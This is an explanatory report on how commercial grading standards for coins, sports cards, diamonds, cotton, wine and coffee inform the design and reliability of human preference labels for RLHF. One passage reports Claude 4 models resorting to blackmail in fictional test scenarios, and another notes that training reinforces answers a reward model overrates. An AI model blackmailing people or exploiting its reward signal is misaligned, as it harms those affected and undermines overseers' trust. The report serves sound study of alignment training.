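# Designing reliable rating scales for human feedback: what commercial grading standards offer AI training

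## What graders do, and how human ratings train AI models

Graders place items on an ordered scale, using a standard that other people could also apply. Buyers of coins, diamonds and raw cotton rely on grades because they often cannot judge the goods themselves, and universities rely on essay scores for a similar reason. Developers of AI language models now pay people to judge which of two answers is better, or how good a single answer is, and use those judgments in training. Two people often disagree about the same pair of answers, and one person may judge the same pair differently on different days. Graders in other fields have struggled with this inconsistency for decades, and some of their remedies may suit AI training.

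In this report, a rater is anyone who assigns a grade or label. A grader is a rater in one of the trades, and an annotator is a rater of AI outputs. The construct is the property people want a scale to measure, such as a coin's state of preservation or an answer's helpfulness.

### The trades

Coin graders judge how well a coin has kept its original condition and give it a number from 1 to 70. The large American grading firms then seal the coin in a plastic holder with the grade on the label. Sports-card grading is similar. *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets* (Jin, Kato and List, 2006) describes how graders inspect a card's edges, corners, surface and centering and combine their findings into one grade on a 10-point scale. A card with no flaws visible under a microscope gets a 10, and one with slight corner wear visible to the naked eye gets about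 a 7. PSA, the first card-grading firm, opened in 1987 and gave only whole-number grades. Two rivals, SGC and Beckett (BGS), entered in 1999 with finer scales.

Diamond graders assess color, clarity and cut, and they judge color by comparing a stone with master stones of known grade. The best-known laboratory is the Gemological Institute of America, a non-profit. US Department of Agriculture (USDA) staff class cotton by grading samples from both sides of each 500-pound bale. Machines have replaced people more in cotton classing than in the other grading trades. According to CottonWorks' *Cotton Fiber Classification*, instruments now measure fiber length, strength, color and most other properties within seconds, and human classers officially judge only foreign matter and special conditions.

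Coffee cuppers brew samples to a fixed recipe, taste them from a spoon and score attributes such as aroma and acidity, traditionally for a total out of 100. At wine competitions, panels of judges taste without seeing the labels and award medals. In large-scale essay scoring, many people mark examination essays against a written scoring guide. "Commercial" describes these graders only loosely, since a government department classes the cotton and non-profit bodies grade many of the diamonds and essays. But they do serve markets. American cotton growers need a USDA classing to take part in the government's price support program, and traders use the same data to price bales.

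### A simple model of a rating

One small model covers all of these trades, and Jin and colleagues state it in its plainest form for cards. Each card has a latent quality q, the true level of the construct, which nobody observes directly. A grader who inspects the card perceives a signal s, equal to the latent quality plus an error e:

s = q + e

The grader also has a set of cutoffs, the points on the quality scale where one grade ends and the next begins. The card gets a 9 if the signal falls between the cutoff for a 9 and the cutoff for a 10.

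A hypothetical example shows how much even a modest grading error matters. Suppose latent quality runs from 0 to 1, a 9 begins at 0.65 and a 10 begins at 0.85, and a card has a latent quality of 0.70. If the grader's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, the card earns a 9 about 62% of the time, an 8 about 31% of the time and a 10 about 7% of the time. Two graders with these same cutoffs and independent errors would agree on its grade only 49% of the time. If both halved their error, they would agree 73% of the time. They would agree much more often on a card in the middle of a grade's range.

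Jin and colleagues estimated these quantities for real graders. In 2002 they sent 216 cards in rotation to PSA, SGC, BGS and three experienced dealers. The firms did not know they were part of an experiment. The researchers recorded each firm's grades and chiseled off the plastic cases before sending the cards on, losing four cards in the process. BGS had the smallest error of the six raters, and PSA's error was about as large as that of the two most experienced dealers. The firms also used different cutoffs, so the same grade from two firms can indicate different quality even when both grade carefully. SGC's cutoff for a 7.5 was nearly the same as PSA's for an 8, and a BGS 9 lay between a PSA 9 and a PSA 10.

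Four terms that matter for AI labels have a natural place in this model.

Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same thing agree, across raters or over time. It is high when errors are small and raters share their cutoffs. (How reliable graders and annotators are in practice is a question for measurement, and the figures vary widely.)

Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. The model above assumes validity, because it centers the signal on the true quality. In practice, a whole group of raters may respond to something else. If every annotator mistakes length for helpfulness, they will agree closely but all be wrong. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, likewise distinguish inconsistent raters from those who are consistent but inaccurate. Agreement within the group cannot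 reveal the second problem, so the check has to come from outside. The dealers in Jin and colleagues' study provided such a check. If all three firms had overlooked an important part of a card's condition, they would have disagreed with the dealers far more than the dealers disagreed with one another, and they did not. This comparison still cannot rule out something that both the firms and the dealers overlooked.

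Severity is a rater's steady tendency to give lower ratings than others do, and leniency is the opposite. A severe grader acts as though every cutoff were higher on the scale. If both cutoffs in the example move up by 0.10, the 0.70 card gets an 8 about 69% of the time, even though the card is the same and the grader's error is no larger. Raters can also differ in how they space their cutoffs. Some avoid the ends of the scale and give mostly middle ratings, which psychometricians call centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found both patterns among 15 trained annotators who had rated news summaries for OpenAI on seven-point scales.

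Drift is a change over time in how a rater or an organization applies an unchanged written standard. In the model, drift moves the cutoffs. A single rater's drift shows up as lower reliability when they regrade old items. If all raters drift together, their agreement on any given day stays high, and only a comparison with earlier grades reveals the change.

### From labels to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but as likely to imitate bad writing as good. Developers then adjust it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. First, annotators rank alternative answers. Second, if several annotators judged the same answers, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by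 majority vote. Third, they fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how people would judge it. Fourth, they train the language model to produce answers that receive high scores from the reward model. A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

A preference label records which of two or more answers a person judged better, and a quality label scores a single answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, used the company's public datasets, which include both kinds of label. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 examples that people scored separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 pairs of answers, each with a preference score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).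 The paper's full reward-model dataset held 82,000 pairs, some made by prompting a stronger model to write a deliberately bad answer.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probability unchanged. To fit the reward model, the developers adjust it to make the labels they collected as probable as possible under the formula. The formula is closely related to the signal model for cards. Suppose an annotator perceives the quality of each answer with some error and picks whichever seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic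 distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the probability of each choice is exactly what the Bradley-Terry formula gives.

The formula also makes it possible to work out what careless labeling does. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. The correct reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. Now suppose that 20% of all labels get flipped at random, through haste, misreading or a slip of the mouse. The share of labels that favor A becomes

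0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

and the fitted gap drops to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. The reward model still puts A first, but by less than half the proper margin. The same arithmetic for other pairs gives:

| Careful raters who prefer A | Labels that favor A after 20% flips | Correct reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
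| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because a larger sample only estimates the 74% more precisely, and 74% is the wrong number. When a fifth of labels are flipped, no more than 80% can favor one answer, so no fitted gap can exceed about 1.39. Clear-cut cases lose most of their margin, while close calls lose less, so the reward model scores serious errors and minor flaws more alike than it should.

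How much harm this does depends on the rest of the training. Many developers penalize the language model for straying far from its starting point, so a larger reward gap produces a larger change in behavior. With a penalty of strength 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of producing A over B by nine, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by less than three. Developers could compensate by weakening the penalty, and some training algorithms rescale rewards anyway. Either would undo a uniform shrinkage, but neither would restore the lost distinction between large and small gaps. Mistakes that annotators share are worse than random flips, because the reward model learns them at full strength.

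### Human labels beside AI judges and rubrics

Developers no longer rely on human labels alone to train AI models. In mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer with a program and train on the result. Where no such check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision: preference comparisons, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or an AI model applies to each answer. In their own papers from late 2025 and 2026, laboratories describe mixing the two in different proportions, usually with an AI judge doing most of the scoring.

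NVIDIA has kept human preferences central to its training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The training data combined HelpSteer3 with a public collection of human votes on chatbot answers and some synthetic safety data. The paper cites evidence that such models handle unfamiliar answers better than older Bradley-Terry reward models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after training on checkable tasks, meant to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. By October 2026, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA was still collecting new preference data, though its reward model now averaged separate scores for each rubric instead of the single overall score it gave earlier.

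The Chinese company StepFun divides tasks similarly in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Rule-based and model-based checkers handle the verifiable tasks. For the rest, a generative reward model trained on curated preference pairs compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. For research reports, an AI judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from large-scale annotation. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labeling, and had the language model itself judge answers using rubrics. It reports that a minimal but diverse set of human annotations was enough. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it trains the model toward the values in a written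 constitution. It does not give the relative weight of each, so its reliance on human ratings is harder to judge.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account from inside the company, shows why the mix has changed. It traces some bad behavior in the Claude 4 models, including blackmail in fictional test scenarios, to alignment training that consisted mostly of chat-based RLHF data and did not cover the models' newer role as agents with access to tools. To fix this, the researchers tried selecting training examples with their preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model), but the results were worse than with a simple AI judge. They thought the preference model was poorly calibrated on good conduct in such settings. Training on documents about the constitution and carefully rewritten AI-generated examples worked much better. In this case, cleaner labels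 on the old chat tasks would probably not have helped.

People are still needed to decide whether an AI judge is any good. The developers of *GLM-5* (2026), another Chinese model, found that scores on a web-search benchmark shifted with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, so they chose the configuration that agreed best with human annotation. People's preferences can also shape the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers trained a model to write a separate rubric for each question, and the reward for matching human preferences contributed most of the improvement. A 2026 pipeline may therefore use fewer human labels, but many of them train or test a judge that will go on to score a very large number of answers. An error in one of those labels can do more damage than an error in one label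 among a hundred thousand. That is a reason to spend more care on each label, although the laboratories' papers do not measure how much the extra care would help.

### Where the two settings differ

A coin in a sealed holder keeps its properties, so a second grader can examine it years later and, in principle, find the same quality. Some other graded goods change. Coffee cools, and the USDA's physical grade standards for cotton are valid for only one year because cotton changes color as it ages. The text of an AI answer is stable, but its quality also depends on the reader and on current facts. An explanation of compound interest that suits a schoolchild is too basic for an accountant, and a correct summary of a tax rule becomes wrong when the law changes. An annotator who does not know who asked, or why, has to guess, and two sensible annotators may guess differently. In the signal model,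 they are then perceiving different latent qualities, so training them to use the scale will not resolve their disagreement.

Graded goods also have prices, which provide an outside check on the grades. Jin and colleagues compared their estimated cutoffs with price-guide figures for 32 baseball cards and found that market prices reflected the differences between the firms. In 1997, they had auctioned the same card with and without its PSA grade. Ordinary collectors changed their bids when they saw the grade and dealers did not, which suggests that the grade gave collectors information that dealers could already see for themselves. The market also gives firms a reason to keep their standards steady. PSA does not print the grading date on its labels, so old and new grades trade side by side, and any visible shift in its standard would anger the owners of cards it has already graded. Individual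 chatbot answers are not bought or resold, so they have no prices to check ratings against and no owners to object when an annotation guideline changes. Developers can track whether users come back or click a thumbs-up, but these are weak substitutes for a price.

A card grader applies the firm's standard, but an annotator may not be applying the developer's. Coyne argues that annotators may be doing any of three things: extending the designers' judgments to new cases, providing independent evidence about some fact or about community opinion, or exercising a degree of authority as representatives of the public. In the first case alone, the developer can simply overrule an annotator who departs from the official answer, as a grading firm would. In the third, disagreement between annotators may be what the developer should record. It is also unclear whether annotators hold settled preferences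 at all. Commercial grading methods carry over most easily where the developer has a definite standard and wants other people to apply it.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the essay-scoring pools of large testing organizations as big and highly trained, with many career raters, and they cite research that found few large rater effects there. AI annotators, by contrast, often come from crowdsourcing sites or join for one temporary project. In a small pool, a few unusually severe or careless annotators can noticeably shift the labels.

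Finally, both settings allow repeated attempts at a high grade, but AI training involves far more of them. A card seller who dislikes a grade can crack open the case and submit the card again, hoping for an error in the seller's favor. With the invented numbers used earlier, the 0.70 card has about a 7% chance of a 10 on each attempt and a 29% chance of at least one 10 in five attempts. Fees eventually stop the seller. During training, a reward model scores millions of a language model's answers at very little cost per answer, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the reward model overrates.

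## How often graders agree with each other and with themselves

To measure reliability, researchers have several people rate the same items independently and compare the results. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same grade. It can mislead because raters who ignored the items would still agree sometimes, and would agree nearly all the time if nearly everything got the same grade.

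### Allowing for chance

Suppose two raters each give the top grade to 90% of items, and they agree on 86% of items. If they had handed out their top grades at random, both would have given one to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both would have withheld it from 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Luck alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

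κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 indicates perfect agreement, and 0 indicates agreement no better than chance. The low kappa in this example points to a real weakness. Each rater marks down ten of the 100 items, but only three of those items are the same, so anyone using the ratings to find bad items would get a largely different list from each rater.

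Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one grade is rarer still. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether edits to 100 test scenarios had changed the intended feature. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time with a kappa of zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula to estimate chance agreement and is more stable when the grades are lopsided, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. For the two raters who agreed on 86% of items, kappa is 0.22 and AC1 is 0.83. Because the two statistics can differ this much on the same ratings, readers also need the underlying counts. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend publishing them beside any single statistic.

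Ordinary kappa treats grades of 8 and 9 as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 1 and 9. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when grades are close, so it is better for ordered grades. Under the common quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and a three-point gap nine times as much. Weighted kappa is usually higher than ordinary kappa on the same ratings, so the two are not interchangeable.

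Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with categories or numbers, and with missing ratings, so it suits large annotation projects, where each person sees only a fraction of the items. In simple cases it barely differs from kappa. For three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts on 100 items, Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a gap of about 0.001 between alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters.

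The intraclass correlation (ICC) is meant for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

Some versions of the ICC leave out the rater variance. If two raters rank every item identically but one always scores a point lower, and the items vary with a standard deviation of one point, the ICC is 1 without the rater term and 0.67 with it, while percent agreement is zero. The version without the term is enough for someone who only wants to rank the items, but comparing scores from different raters requires the version with it. There are also separate versions for a single rater's score and for a panel's average, and the panel figure is always higher when the raters agree better than chance but imperfectly.

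Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 recent papers on AI judges and found that they rarely stated how they handled ties and invalid answers. Reporting many statistics at once does not necessarily add evidence. For yes-or-no verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation are all the same number. Averages can also conceal a weak criterion. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch's paper, raters reach a kappa of 0.9 on an easy, common criterion and 0.2 on a hard, rare one. Pooling all their decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, and averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

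### Six graders and 212 cards

In the card-grading experiment, Jin and colleagues rotated the cards in nine groups over three rounds, so that no firm consistently got them after the others had handled them. To keep the firms from suspecting a test, they used different customer names and addresses in each round and paid the usual fees of $6.50 to $9 a card. The three dealers had eight, 14 and 14 years of experience. The results cover the 212 cards that remained undamaged.

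Percent agreement would have been a poor measure here. PSA gave 134 of the cards a 9 and 66 an 8. BGS gave only 40 cards a 9 and put 124 at 8.5, a grade that PSA did not offer. With those totals, the two firms could have given the same number to at most 84 of the 212 cards, even if neither had made an error.

The researchers therefore compared the order in which graders placed the cards. The 212 cards make 22,366 pairs. Two graders strongly disagreed about a pair if one graded card A above card B and the other graded B above A. Two firms strongly disagreed on 5 to 7% of pairs, two dealers on 10 to 13%, and a firm and a dealer on 7 to 13%. Milder disagreement, where one grader gave both cards the same grade and the other did not, occurred on 41 to 49% of pairs. Much of that comes from the coarse scales, since a firm that uses only whole-number grades has to give many unequal cards the same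 grade. An undated sociological study, *Ranking sport card certification companies*, also found the companies' ratings "remarkably similar" and concluded that collectors had little basis for ranking the companies as they did.

Experience made a bigger difference than the choice of firm. In the 1997 auctions, Jin and colleagues asked bidders what grade PSA would give each of four ungraded cards. On a ten-point scale, the dealers' guesses for a card had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.1 points, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for ordinary collectors.

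Counting disagreements does not reveal their cause. Two graders may put cards in different orders because one of them misperceives the cards, and they may give different numbers simply because their cutoffs differ. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the signal model to all the grades at once. These are the estimates, on a quality scale that runs from 0 to 1:

| Grader | Error (standard deviation) | Cutoff for an 8 | Cutoff for a 9 | Cutoff for a 10 |
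|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.155 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| SGC | 0.122 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| BGS | 0.091 | 0.36 | 0.79 | gave none |
| Dealer, 8 years | 0.252 | 0.10 | 0.90 | gave none |
| Dealer, 14 years (first) | 0.162 | 0.29 | 0.75 | gave none |
| Dealer, 14 years (second) | 0.151 | 0.25 | 0.63 | gave none |

The error estimates are uncertain. BGS was more precise than PSA by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between PSA and SGC could be due to chance.

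On these estimates, a card with a latent quality of 0.70 would get a 9 from PSA about 76% of the time and an 8.5 from BGS about 80% of the time. The two firms would give it the same grade only about 13% of the time, although PSA would repeat its own grade in 62% of cases and BGS in 66%. A conversion table would help a lot, because a BGS 8.5 begins at almost the same quality (0.55) as a PSA 9 (0.57). More training would hardly help, though a manager who saw only the 13% might order it. A conversion table can't correct the grades of the dealer with eight years' experience, because his main problem is error. He would have to examine cards more carefully, or someone would have to average his grades with other people's.

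Each grader saw each card only once, so the model counts a grader's stable preferences, such as a dealer's unusually strong concern for centering, as error along with his momentary slips. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the two are statistically indistinguishable in their data. Separating them requires the same person to grade the same card again.

### The same wine, several times

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) measured how consistently judges scored the same wine from 2005 to 2008. Panels of four expert judges received flights of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% occasionally scored the same wine anywhere from Bronze to Gold. Judges were more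 consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Differences between the wines alone explained the differences in awards for only about half of the panels.

It is hard for a judge to place all three pours in the same medal group. If each pour has a 70% chance of landing in the judge's usual group, all three land there only 34% of the time. So the 10% figure does not mean that the other 90% of judges were guessing.

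Gawell and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, reported more favorable results from a larger group. Over 15 years, 571 people on an advanced tasting course in Australia, three-quarters of them winemakers, used a 20-point scale to score wines that included hidden duplicates. About two-thirds of the tasters showed a statistically significant relationship between their first and second scores for red wines, but only half did for whites. Most tasters were consistent when the researchers measured the gap between the two scores. The rate at which both scores fell in the same quality category ranged from moderate to very high, and was again better for reds. The tasters knew they were being assessed, though not which wines were used to test them, and this may have made them more careful than judges at an ordinary competition.

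*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), by Jeffrey Bodington, reports results that fall between these two. In four tastings, about a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency on repeated wines and two-thirds came within two ranks, which is closer than chance would produce. In a later review, *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (2023), Bodington points out that two glasses from one bottle may really taste different, because the preceding wine leaves traces, palates tire, and wine changes with air and temperature. Some of the inconsistency in these studies may therefore come from the wine and the order of tasting.

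Bodington also reports how well judges agreed with one another at the 2019 California State Fair. Most correlations between pairs of judges fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Single judges at that level are weak instruments, but panels can be much better. If r is the typical correlation between two raters and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

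The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used for more than a century, predicts the reliability of several raters' average score from r, the correlation between individual raters. With r = 0.5, three raters reach 0.75 and ten reach 0.91. With r = 0.3, three raters reach only 0.56. Gawel and Godden likewise found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, though the gain was less clear for whites. Averaging reduces only the errors that raters do not share, so a bias common to the whole panel would remain.

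### Agreement in AI labels

Early preference labels were not very reliable. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported 63% agreement with their annotators, as quoted in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). If each answer wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26. For MT-Bench, a 2023 test in which people compared chatbots' answers, *MindTailor* (2026) cites agreement between human judges of about 63% with ties included and 81% without them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) remeasured the human judgments in MT-Bench and found 82.7% raw agreement but an alpha of only 0.478.

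Newer datasets do not show consistently higher agreement. The annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* agreed 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.25. Those who checked a sample of 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), a system for generating preference data, agreed almost 80% of the time. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, three annotators judged 150 pairs and were unanimous on 51% of them. They split two to one on the rest, so only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agreed in each of those cases. Average agreement between two annotators was therefore 0.51 + 0.49/3, or about 67%. Correcting for a chance level of 50% gives 0.35, which matches the alpha that *PADMÉ* reports. Agreement varied widely within the panel, with kappa between individual annotators ranging from 0.12 to 0.63.

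The card firms contradicted each other on 5 to 7% of pairs, while these annotators picked opposite answers on roughly 20 to 40%. The comparison favors the card graders because they could leave two cards tied, and often did. Two cards drawn at random may also differ more obviously than two answers from good language models.

Graders seem to agree more when the question is specific. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each pair against a written criterion specific to that pair, instead of a broad one such as helpfulness. They reached an alpha of 0.701. The project also dropped 23% of its samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree. The written criteria, the choice of annotators and the filtering may all have contributed to the agreement, and the figures do not separate their effects.

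High agreement figures deserve particular suspicion when the data have been filtered. NVIDIA's preference dataset, HelpSteer3, has one of the highest published figures, a weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. They say this contributed to the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

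In an extreme case, if five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always match, so keeping the three who agree most produces perfect agreement from random choices. Wang and colleagues' annotators were not choosing at random, and their six-step scale leaves more room for disagreement to remain. Still, 0.890 measures agreement only among the labels kept after selection. It does not predict how closely two new annotators would agree on a new pair, and it is not fairly comparable to an unfiltered figure such as the 0.350 in *PADMÉ*.

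Annotators who label quality can also differ in where they set the cutoffs between scores. Agreement on the helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2* (2024) rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average ratings of aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 only 10% of the time, and another used them 81% of the time. These annotators disagree partly because their cutoffs differ, as PSA's and BGS's do, so exact agreement between their scores would understate how similarly they see the items.

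Averaging grades across a panel makes quality labels more reliable, as it does with wine scores. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid contractors graded documents from search results for relevance, with at least three people grading each document. The average grades from two independent panels had a rank correlation of 0.773. If each panel had three members, the Spearman-Brown formula, worked backward, gives a reliability of only about 0.53 for a single contractor. A developer who trains on one label per item gets reliability closer to 0.53 than to 0.773.

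### When annotators judge the same pair twice

All of these figures compare different people, who may disagree because of carelessness, different cutoffs or different views of what makes an answer good. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, distinguish tasks with an objective answer, where disagreement is noise, from tasks where it reflects valid differences in perspective. When an annotator contradicts their own earlier label, differences between people can't be the cause. The annotator may have changed their mind, but over a few days a slip or a weak preference is more likely.

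Papers on language processing rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves, according to *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues. Its 2023 version also describes experiments on four labeling tasks, in which people gave inconsistent answers when they saw the same items again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, so the paper looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator there had scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

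*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested how often people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess who was asking or why. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, with a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test their models. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

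Taken at face value, 68% agreement implies a lot of noise. If a person reverses each label at random with probability e, two of their labels for the same pair match with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.68 gives e = 0.20, the same error rate that cut the fitted reward gap between two answers from 2.2 to 1.05 in the earlier example. Real errors are probably more common on close pairs, where a reversal does less damage.

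The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between people, so a retest can help explain it. Two annotators with identical preferences who each reverse 20% of their labels independently will agree with each other only 68% of the time. Average agreement between annotators in *PADMÉ*, which used different material, was also 68%. If those annotators labeled the same pairs again and matched their own earlier choices about 68% of the time, random error could account for all their disagreement, and averaging over more people would be a sensible remedy. If they matched their earlier choices 90% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between them. The developer would then have to decide whose standard to follow, because a larger panel would only estimate the split in opinion more precisely.

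## Deciding what to grade

Two annotators can notice the same things in a pair of answers and still disagree about which is better. Suppose answer A is accurate but curt, and answer B is friendly but gets a date wrong. Both annotators notice the error and the tone, but one cares more about accuracy and picks A, while the other picks B. If the developer had asked about accuracy and tone separately, the annotators would have agreed on both, and the developer would have known that they disagreed only about how much each one matters.

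The grading trades also have to choose between one overall grade and a separate grade for each quality, and they have chosen differently.

### Diamonds, cards and coins

A full diamond report from the Gemological Institute of America lists weight, color and clarity separately, along with cut for standard round stones, and gives no overall grade. A buyer who wants a large stone and doesn't mind a faint yellow tint can make that trade without the Institute having to judge whether it is worthwhile. Separate grades are useful only if the goods differ on them. In 2025 the Institute announced that it would stop using its natural-diamond color and clarity grades for laboratory-grown stones, because nearly all of them fell within a narrow range, and would sort them into "premium" and "standard" instead.

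PSA prints a single overall grade, while Beckett also prints subgrades for centering, corners, edges and surface. The weakest subgrade counts for more in Beckett's overall grade, so a card with three subgrades of 9.5 and one of 7 ends up well below its average of about 8.9. This makes sense to collectors because one crushed corner spoils a card, however good the other corners are. Scoring each quality separately may help to explain Beckett's small grading error in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but Beckett also had different staff and a finer scale than PSA, so the experiment can't show that the subgrades were the cause.

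Coin graders have argued about which qualities belong in the grade. Numismatic News' *Strike, eye appeal affect value*, a column by one of the developers of "technical" grading, explains how that system began. Staff at the American Numismatic Association's authentication service recorded each coin's wear and marks as strictly as they could, so that they could recognize it later if its owner lost it or someone questioned it. They ignored eye appeal and mentioned a weak strike (detail missing because the dies had not fully pressed the design into the metal) only as a note. A coin with no wear was graded "Uncirculated" whether it was beautiful or a splotchy brown.

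Technical grading worked for identifying coins but not for pricing them. The large commercial firms, PCGS and NGC, instead based their standards on dealers' existing practice of grading a coin by its perceived value. In this "market" grading, strike and eye appeal affect the number, and graders may overlook a trace of rubbing on an attractive coin's high points. Both approaches are now in use. According to Collectors Key, the Association's beginner's guide applies technical grading mostly to circulated coins and market grading to those in mint state.

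Buyers can't always tell what went into a market grade. Greg Reynolds, in *How Will Collectors Interpret Certified Coin Grades in the Future?*, describes a 1799 silver dollar that PCGS graded 66 despite a large, distracting fingerprint on the front. Most of the experts he interviewed thought it deserved a 65. It sold in 2012 for $260,000, a typical price for a 65, while a true 66 would probably have brought at least $350,000. Bidders could not tell from the grade whether the graders had missed the fingerprint or had seen it and decided that the rest of the coin made up for it.

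The firms have since put some of the detail back. NGC adds a plus sign for coins at the high end of their grade and a star for exceptional eye appeal, according to the Royal Mint's *NGC Coin Grading Scale*. CoinWeek's *Why Are Some Coins in the Same Grade Worth More Than Others* lists separate notes for strike and color as well.

### How coffee took its score apart

For two decades, coffee buyers and sellers relied on a 100-point form that the Specialty Coffee Association's American predecessor released in 2004. Chris Kornman of the importer Royal Coffee explains how it worked. The form had ten attributes worth ten points each. Tasters scored seven of them, including flavor, acidity and body, from 6 ("good") to 10 in quarter-point steps. For uniformity, cleanness and sweetness, they tasted five cups and gave two points for each cup that passed. Good coffee almost always got these 30 points.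 With them, a coffee with the lowest mark on all seven scaled attributes would get 72, and anything over 80 counted as "specialty".

*A System to Assess Coffee Value* (Fernández-Alduenda, Ionescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the association's reasons for replacing the form. Most scores fell between 80 and 88, a narrow range on a 100-point scale. Contracts quoted the total score and nothing else about the coffee. Some cuppers practiced "reverse cupping", choosing a total first and then filling in attribute marks that added up to it.

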